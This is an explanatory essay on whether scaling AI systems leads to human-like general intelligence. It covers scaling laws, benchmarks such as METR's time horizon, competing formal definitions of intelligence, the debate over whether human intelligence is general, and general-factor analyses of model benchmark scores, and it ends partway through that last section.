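# Does scaling generality in AI systems converge on human-like general intelligence?

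## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities range as widely as a person's. For most of the field's history, researchers built each program for one job, so a program that played chess could not read a letter. A single large language model can translate, write software, explain a tax rule and work through a physics problem. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which a developer trains to predict text. Developers have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means using more parameters, more data and more computation, in training or while the model produces an answer.

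Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, though researchers dispute its exact definition. It has two aspects, breadth and depth, which are easy to confuse. Breadth is the number and variety of tasks on which a system is at least somewhat useful. Depth is how hard a task within one field can be before the system fails. For example, a traveller with phrasebooks for twenty languages has breadth, while a translator of Finnish patent law has depth.

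Scaling has clearly made AI systems broad. It is not yet known whether more scaling will deepen their abilities in each field until they reach human-like general intelligence, or whether some abilities will stay out of reach without a different design. It is also unclear whether training leads to the same kind of intelligence as evolution did. Evolution produced general intelligence in animals that had to find food, avoid predators and raise young, long before any of them could speak. A language model starts by learning from text written by humans, who were already generally intelligent. Training for generality may therefore follow a different course from evolution and produce a system that is just as capable as a human but has different strengths and gaps, and reaches its answers in a different way.

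### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the technical description of a family of models that anyone can download, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training text of trillions of tokens. At each position in the text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step an enormous number of times across the text.

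Nobody programs grammar or geography into the model, but both help it predict text. To guess the word after "the capital of Peru is", a model needs a fact about Peru, and to guess the last line of a worked calculation, it has to do something close to the calculation. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells the journalist George Musser that predicting the next word is nominally a single narrow task, but doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

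A pretrained model can continue any text, but that alone doesn't make it useful. The next large step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. In current models, most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number is right, so this stage most strongly trains the abilities that can be checked this way. The method is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to see, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

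Developers also use extra computation while the model is answering. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the chain can be longer for harder problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a system that chose when to reply at once and when to think for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models arrived, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

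A model on its own takes in tokens and puts out tokens. Everything else it appears to do depends on a harness, the software around the model that gives it inputs, memory and tools. When a model "runs" a program, it writes the code, and the harness executes it and pastes the result back into the model's input. Harnesses also help with long jobs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Older harnesses summarized the session when the window filled, which lost detail. OpenAI introduced a harness with *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier ones.

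Any test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, which makes it hard to say how much of an improvement comes from scaling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, choose a harness for each model, repair spurious failures on a small practice set, and then run the main test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the progress of early 2026 probably came from harnesses, code interpreters and similar tools. But in one small case a month later, a better model made most of a harness unnecessary. Earlier Claude models, made by the company Anthropic, could play the video game Pokémon FireRed only with a harness that supplied maps and navigation aids. Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever Released*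 reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots with almost no help.

### The scaling law, and what it leaves out

Developers can predict one result of pretraining rather well before they pay for it. That result is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the logarithm, reverse the sign and average over the text. A loss of zero would mean perfect foresight. Some researchers call the same quantity log-perplexity. The usual scaling law is

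loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the law in this form in 2022 and found that both exponents were near 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many parameters cut the size term in half but don't change the data term, so a developer has to increase both N and D. Since the computation needed for training grows roughly as N times D, each halving of the two terms together takes about a hundred times as much computation.

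The constants hold for one training recipe, and a better training method can change them. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2026. In November the company published a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, giving the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February. In OpenAI's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computation. The sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who relays Ord's worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is an artefact.

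Mowshowitz draws a more useful lesson from the flat part of the curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss. GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the formula doesn't cover. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. So "scaling works" can mean at least two different things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

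Even within pretraining, the law predicts loss but not particular abilities. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall by the same amount whether the model becomes slightly better at many easy guesses or much better at a few hard ones. At a loss of about 0.99, OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91 they could benefit from reasoning step by step, and below 0.8 they became formidable in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Nobody knows E either, so nobody knows how much further loss can fall. Two people can therefore accept the scaling law completely and still disagree about whether scaling leads to general intelligence.

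### What the strongest public models can do

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are at or near the front and, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, tied on one broad index, with Google's Gemini 4 close by. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works for days on loosely specified engineering problems while directing more than a thousand copies of AI agents. In one trial, it started from an empty folder and in eight days produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also controls robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same models perform unevenly. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer but 41.3%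 on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of freelance projects clients pay for, up from 17.9% for its predecessor. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Three senses of convergence

Researchers call this unevenness, measured against the human pattern, jaggedness. It shows why "converging on human-like intelligence" is ambiguous, since the phrase can refer to a system's level of ability, its profile of strengths and weaknesses, or how it works internally.

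Convergence in level means that AI reaches or passes human performance on every ability people have. A system would have converged in level if it could diagnose patients, teach children, repair a boiler, run a kitchen and do everything else people do at least as well as the people who do it, regardless of how it worked internally. There is no reason for progress to stop at that point. "The human level is an arbitrary point," the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser.

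Convergence in profile means that the pattern of AI strengths and weaknesses comes to resemble the human pattern. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly also watch a new film and discuss its plot, a task Marcus gives as an example of what software benchmarks leave untested. We could safely infer the second ability from the first in an AI system only if its profile matched the human one.

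Convergence in workings means that AI comes to represent the world, learn and make mistakes as people do. One test is whether language is separate from reasoning, as it is in humans. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas holds that language models have no such clean division. If that is right, they work differently from people even when they give the same answers.

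A system's level of ability, its profile across tasks and its internal workings can vary separately. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a handful of promising lines and relies on a memory for patterns. The machine passed the human level by very different means, and only at chess. A toddler has fully human workings but is nowhere near the adult level. Even a system that was better than people at everything could still have a profile unlike a human's, if it were a million times better at arithmetic and barely better at comforting a friend.

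### Why forecasters care

Nobody can measure every ability, so forecasters measure some and extrapolate the trend. The measure they use most is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year and reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

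That is a forecast about software. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this use because the tasks are so unlike real work, since a computer can score all of them and none involves dealing with other agents. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points. Whether the software forecast extends to those fields depends on whether their trends keep the same pace. Suppose that AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, the software forecast applies to that field about two years later. If it hardly grows, because no checker exists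 to train against, the field will keep falling further behind software.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap between benchmark results and practical ability is already wide in AI research itself. *Research acceleration*, published by the company in November 2026, estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This implies that the agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours, though the tasks and estimation methods differ. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy technologist and writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. But the doubling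 in OpenAI's success rate since March is equally consistent with practical ability improving more slowly than benchmark results and with it improving at the same rate after a delay, and seven months of data are not enough to tell which is happening.

Disagreement of this sort leads to very different forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, while the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions, but people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions. According to the paper, one of the questions behind the disagreement is whether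 current designs will keep improving with scale or reach a limit inherent in the designs.

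## What generality means and whether people have it

Without a definition of AGI, nobody can tell whether it has arrived. "Can do most of what a person can do" was good enough while every program fell far short. It is less useful now that Claude can help prove a famous theorem but still fails at most freelance jobs. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions. They differ mainly in whether they measure what a system can already do or how well it learns, and in whether they compare it with people or consider every task that a computer could set.

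### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the widest proposal, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that an agent can act on and that returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

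The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

The weights must be unequal because it is impossible to average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because intelligent learners prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and consider that the intelligent answer, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

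The formula contains nothing about people or about how the agent works, so in principle it applies equally to a person, an octopus and a computer program. But no program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a version for testing real agents. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that adding up rewards in this way assumes a single scale for comparing success in all environments, and such a scale may not exist.

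### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become skilled at any task that its developers know about in advance. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

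Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts to learn, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Both are in the denominator, so a system that needed more of either gets a lower score for the same skill.

Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that a system must still supply beyond its priors and the simplest rule that fits its training data. Suppose a learner sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would pass. If the simplest rule from training already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the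 score.

These quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly either. Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles as a practical test of the idea. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he averages only over tasks that matter to people. He argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we know how to assess.

### Separating capability from generality

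Both formulas give a single number that combines how able a system is with how widely its ability extends. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They arrange tasks by difficulty, using a measure such as the number of items to remember, and plot ψ(h), the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ.

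Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve is a single step. To measure the distance from that ideal, the researchers calculate M, the area under h × ψ(h), and then

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  generality = 1 / spread

For a perfect step, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. A system that solves some hard tasks but fails at easy ones has a large spread and therefore low generality. By this measure, an assistant that could do simple things in every field, and nothing harder, would be very general but not very capable.

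The researchers applied the metric to existing test results. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to work out missing letters in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they failed simple series with other kinds of pattern. But on a benchmark of simple reinforcement learning tasks, the machines were more general than people at a similar level of capability. And when 496 people solved mazes, about 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

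### Definitions with people as the standard

The best-known definition from an AI company is a grid that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions of its two axes. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the levels. A "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The models of 2024 reached only "emerging", the level below competent.

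In the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add their own graded scale for generality. The original grid's levels need more detail before anyone can apply them consistently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't fully specify how percentiles translate into levels or who may revise the benchmarks.

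*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and gives AI systems a score instead of a level. The score covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. They come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10%, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Between the two models, visual processing rose from 0 to 40% of its maximum and auditory processing from 0 to 60%, while speed stayed at 30%.

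Because the total is a plain average, strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. For this reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a different measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly that existing tests, including this one, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

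### One example

The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two systems, as an example adapted from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows. Two systems each average 62.5% on six tasks of increasing difficulty. The even system scores 62.5% on every task. The uneven system scores 100% on the three easiest, 75% on the fourth and 0% on the two hardest. In this example, the tasks have complexities of one to six bits, so their weights in Legg and Hutter's sum run from 1/2 down to 1/64, and each task covers one unit of difficulty.

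| Measure | Even system | Uneven system | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: plain average | 62.5% | 62.5% | Neither |
| Morris and colleagues: tasks passed, if a typical skilled adult scores 60% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Even |
| Morris and colleagues: tasks passed, if a typical skilled adult scores 70% | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Uneven |
| Legg and Hutter: sum weighted by simplicity | 0.62 | 0.92 | Uneven |
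| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: generality | 0.34 | 2.31 | Uneven |
| Chollet: learning efficiency | Unknown | Unknown | Scores alone can't settle it |

The uneven system does well on the weighted sum and on generality because it fails only the hardest tasks. If its scores were reversed, so that it failed the two easiest tasks and did perfectly on the three hardest, its average would still be 62.5%, but its weighted sum would fall to 0.20 and its generality to 0.24, both well below the even system's. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is zero if any score is zero. The uneven system would therefore get zero whichever tasks it failed, while the even system would keep its 62.5%.

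Chollet's measure depends on how much prior knowledge and experience each system needed, which test scores don't show. If both systems reached the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed half as much in total would score twice as high. The example also treats simple tasks as easy, which isn't always correct. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but requires no intelligence.

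### A chess engine, Gato and a child

Deep Blue earned almost the maximum reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue would score below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward, since that program earns a little reward in almost every environment. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue in their grid as a "virtuoso" narrow system. It would score very low on Chollet's measure because its programmers supplied most of the solution.

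The generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues depends on the choice of tasks. A chess engine would have low generality on a mixed set because it fails at trivial tasks outside chess, but it may look quite general on a set that contains only chess. They analysed two championships for chess programs, using the opponent's final score as the measure of difficulty. The average generality was 0.73 in one and 0.41 in the other, on a scale from −1 to +1. These numbers describe how consistently the programs beat weaker opponents and are not evidence of general intelligence in the usual sense.

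DeepMind's Gato (2022) is harder to classify. This single neural network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of the expert score on about 450 of them. It was clearly not narrow, but its modest performance and limited ability to learn new skills keep it far from the competent level of the general column. Legg and Hutter's sum would probably put it above Deep Blue. Chollet's measure would rate it low, since most of its skill came from extensive training on those same tasks. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define generality, Gato's depends on whether the tasks it did badly on were the hard ones, which a count of tasks doesn't show.

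The definitions can also rank people differently. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a chemist with a doctorate easily outscores a bright ten-year-old because knowledge of history, science and calculus counts. An adult who had never been to school would also lose many points, which suggests that the definition partly measures education. Chollet's measure removes most of the advantage of education, and the child may score higher if she learns more from the same experience. Legg and Hutter attribute the disagreement to the time allowed. The chemist does better if both must perform at once, but the child may do well if there is time to learn.

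By the metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the chemist is more capable but less general than a child who can do easy tasks in every field and no hard ones, which fits the ordinary meaning of "specialist". The child's curve is steep. The chemist can do all the same tasks and also some very hard ones in a single field, which gives the chemist's curve a long tail and increases the spread.

### The dispute over human generality

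Most of these definitions assume that people are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, disagrees. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

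LeCun and three co-authors then set out the case in full. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People adapt very well to tasks that resemble those challenges and badly to many others.
3. The tasks people can learn are a tiny part of all possible tasks.
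4. An intelligence limited to such a small part is specialized, however impressive it may be.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. An ordinary computer can easily beat him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Chollet notes that people are nearly optimal at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task close to ordinary navigation. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, do less well in three and are practically helpless in four. But Chollet also stresses that human abilities extend far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. People can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, though neither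 skill helped their ancestors survive. Hassabis similarly points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. It states that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. A related result about prediction is easier to see. Suppose you are shown the first two of three binary digits and have to predict the third. Each opening pair has one continuation that fits your rule and one that doesn't, so any fixed rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, and no rule does better than another over all eight.

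This depends on all eight strings being equally likely. In the real world, patterns tend to continue, so a rule that expects them to continue will be right more often. Chollet points out that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and the tasks that matter in our universe don't have one. Legg and Hutter's weights aren't uniform either, which is why some agents can score far higher than others on their measure.

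The theorem shows that no system can beat all others at every possible task, and that every learner needs some assumptions about its world. It doesn't show that those assumptions must be narrow. For example, assuming that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them is useful in a kitchen, a laboratory and a courtroom. The theorem also can't explain why a person can learn so many more things than Deep Blue could, since it applies equally to both. It refutes a claim of universal intelligence that Hassabis doesn't make. *Response to Blake Richards* had already answered this kind of objection by distinguishing "general" in the sense of "not specific" from "general" in the sense of "universal".

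Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from limited resources. A system has finite memory, time and energy, so one that uses them on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many. They cite AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting protein structures because it was designed for that job. But they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also help when the tasks have something in common. How much performance a system loses by being broad is therefore an empirical question. The results of 2026 suggest that the loss can be small, since the Claude models that prove theorems and write operating systems are general-purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such models may specialize internally, by sending different tasks through different parts of the network. That may be true, but it would still mean that one system can be both broad and deep.

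Hassabis replies that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines (theoretical computers with unlimited memory), which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. His argument also has a weak point, because by that standard a laptop with enough storage is just as general as a brain. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real limits on memory, time and attention mean people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but this doesn't show that people lack generality in any useful sense. Generality comes in degrees, and people have vastly more of it than Deep Blue without being universal, as *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* from If Anyone Builds It argues.

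Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once both sides specify which tasks they mean. People are very general across the tasks that occur in human life and quite specialized among all computable tasks. A practical disagreement remains about what AI researchers should aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues want them to abandon AGI as a goal and pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything they do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which is close to Chollet's definition without the human benchmark. But they don't specify which tasks count as useful, so the problem of choosing the tasks remains.

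### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science. They concluded that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

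Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the four did the work, summarizes their argument that general intelligence requires strong performance across a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They say it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has, or a humanlike way of thinking, since the human brain is only one possible design. The four then describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, where people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two, and that we credit other people with general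 intelligence on much less evidence.

The engineer Karthik Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, points out that if AGI has to do almost everything "a human" can do, it matters which human we mean. No actual person matches the best experts in every field. Duraisamy accepts that models have expert-level ability in many areas but calls it "jagged". He thinks full AGI is close but hasn't arrived.

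In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour isn't enough to establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they produce it in much the same way as we do. The objection concerns convergence in how systems work, and it succeeds against any definition based on behaviour alone. It has less force against Chollet's definition, because the table would contain every answer from the start and so get no credit for learning. The thought experiment also can't settle how a real model produces its answers, since a real model is far too small to be such a table.

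Daniel Story pointed out an inconsistency in the comment. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics reply that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, the authors call the demand for a body anthropocentric, although their own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system could be generally intelligent and still lack abilities that every healthy person has.

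Will Conner, another reader at Daily Nous, thought Chen and colleagues had dismissed autonomy too quickly. Models mostly act when somebody gives them a task, whereas general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Their paper compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The comparison shows that a system can be intelligent without taking the initiative, but not that it could cope when nobody has told it what the problem is.

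The definition in Chen and colleagues' *Nature* comment differs most from others in how it treats learning. Critics object that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, and that the difference will show when both take up a new game. The models of early 2026 could therefore count as generally intelligent by the *Nature* comment's standard and still be well behind people by Chollet's.

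Two of the scientists who build the models have also disagreed with the comment's conclusion. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, so he considers people general but not yet the models (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still lacked the ability to make real breakthroughs and to learn from experience. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real breakthrough, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that a model can keep learning from its own work, as a mathematician does.

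## Whether AI abilities rise together and how their profile compares with a person's

If training a model heavily on mathematics also makes it better at law, planning and reading charts, developers could approach human-level general intelligence by working on whatever is easiest to train. If the model only gets better at mathematics, every other ability will need its own work, and the model could stay far behind people wherever nobody does that work. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

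### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at working out the next shape in a pattern. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, called g, contributed to all the scores. Later researchers found the same positive correlations across many tests and cultures, and evidence of a similar factor in mice.

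One way to extract the factor is principal component analysis. The researcher puts every test on the same scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. If it accounts for 50% of the variance, replacing all of a person's results with that one number keeps half of the differences between people.

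When every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is easy to calculate:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For example, ten tests with correlations of 0.45 give a share of about 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the typical share for people at 40–60%. The formula also shows why we can't directly compare shares from different studies. With the same correlations, using fewer tests gives a larger share, which makes the test-takers look more general. Four tests with correlations of 0.45 give 59%, and four tests with no correlation at all still give 25%.

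A large first component doesn't prove that people have a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small mental processes, because the tests would share some of them. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other grow. Reading builds vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. The correlations are well established, but psychologists still disagree about their cause.

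### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and Krakauer reports that they found a factor accounting for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence. The scores gave good evidence of acquired knowledge but little of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

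Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explains about half of the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023, among models with at least eight scores. All the benchmarks have positive and fairly even weights on this component. Epoch filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, which may make the scores look more closely related than they are.

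In a separate analysis of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Correlations between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were almost as high as those within a category.

Because the benchmarks agree so well, Epoch can summarize each model with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that

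score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. One capability number per model is therefore a good approximation, at least for the abilities that benchmarks test.

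### How release dates and size inflate the correlations

The models of 2025 beat those of 2019 at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks will be strongly correlated across a sample that includes both generations, even if developers improved the two abilities entirely separately. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but the correlation is much weaker among children who are all ten.

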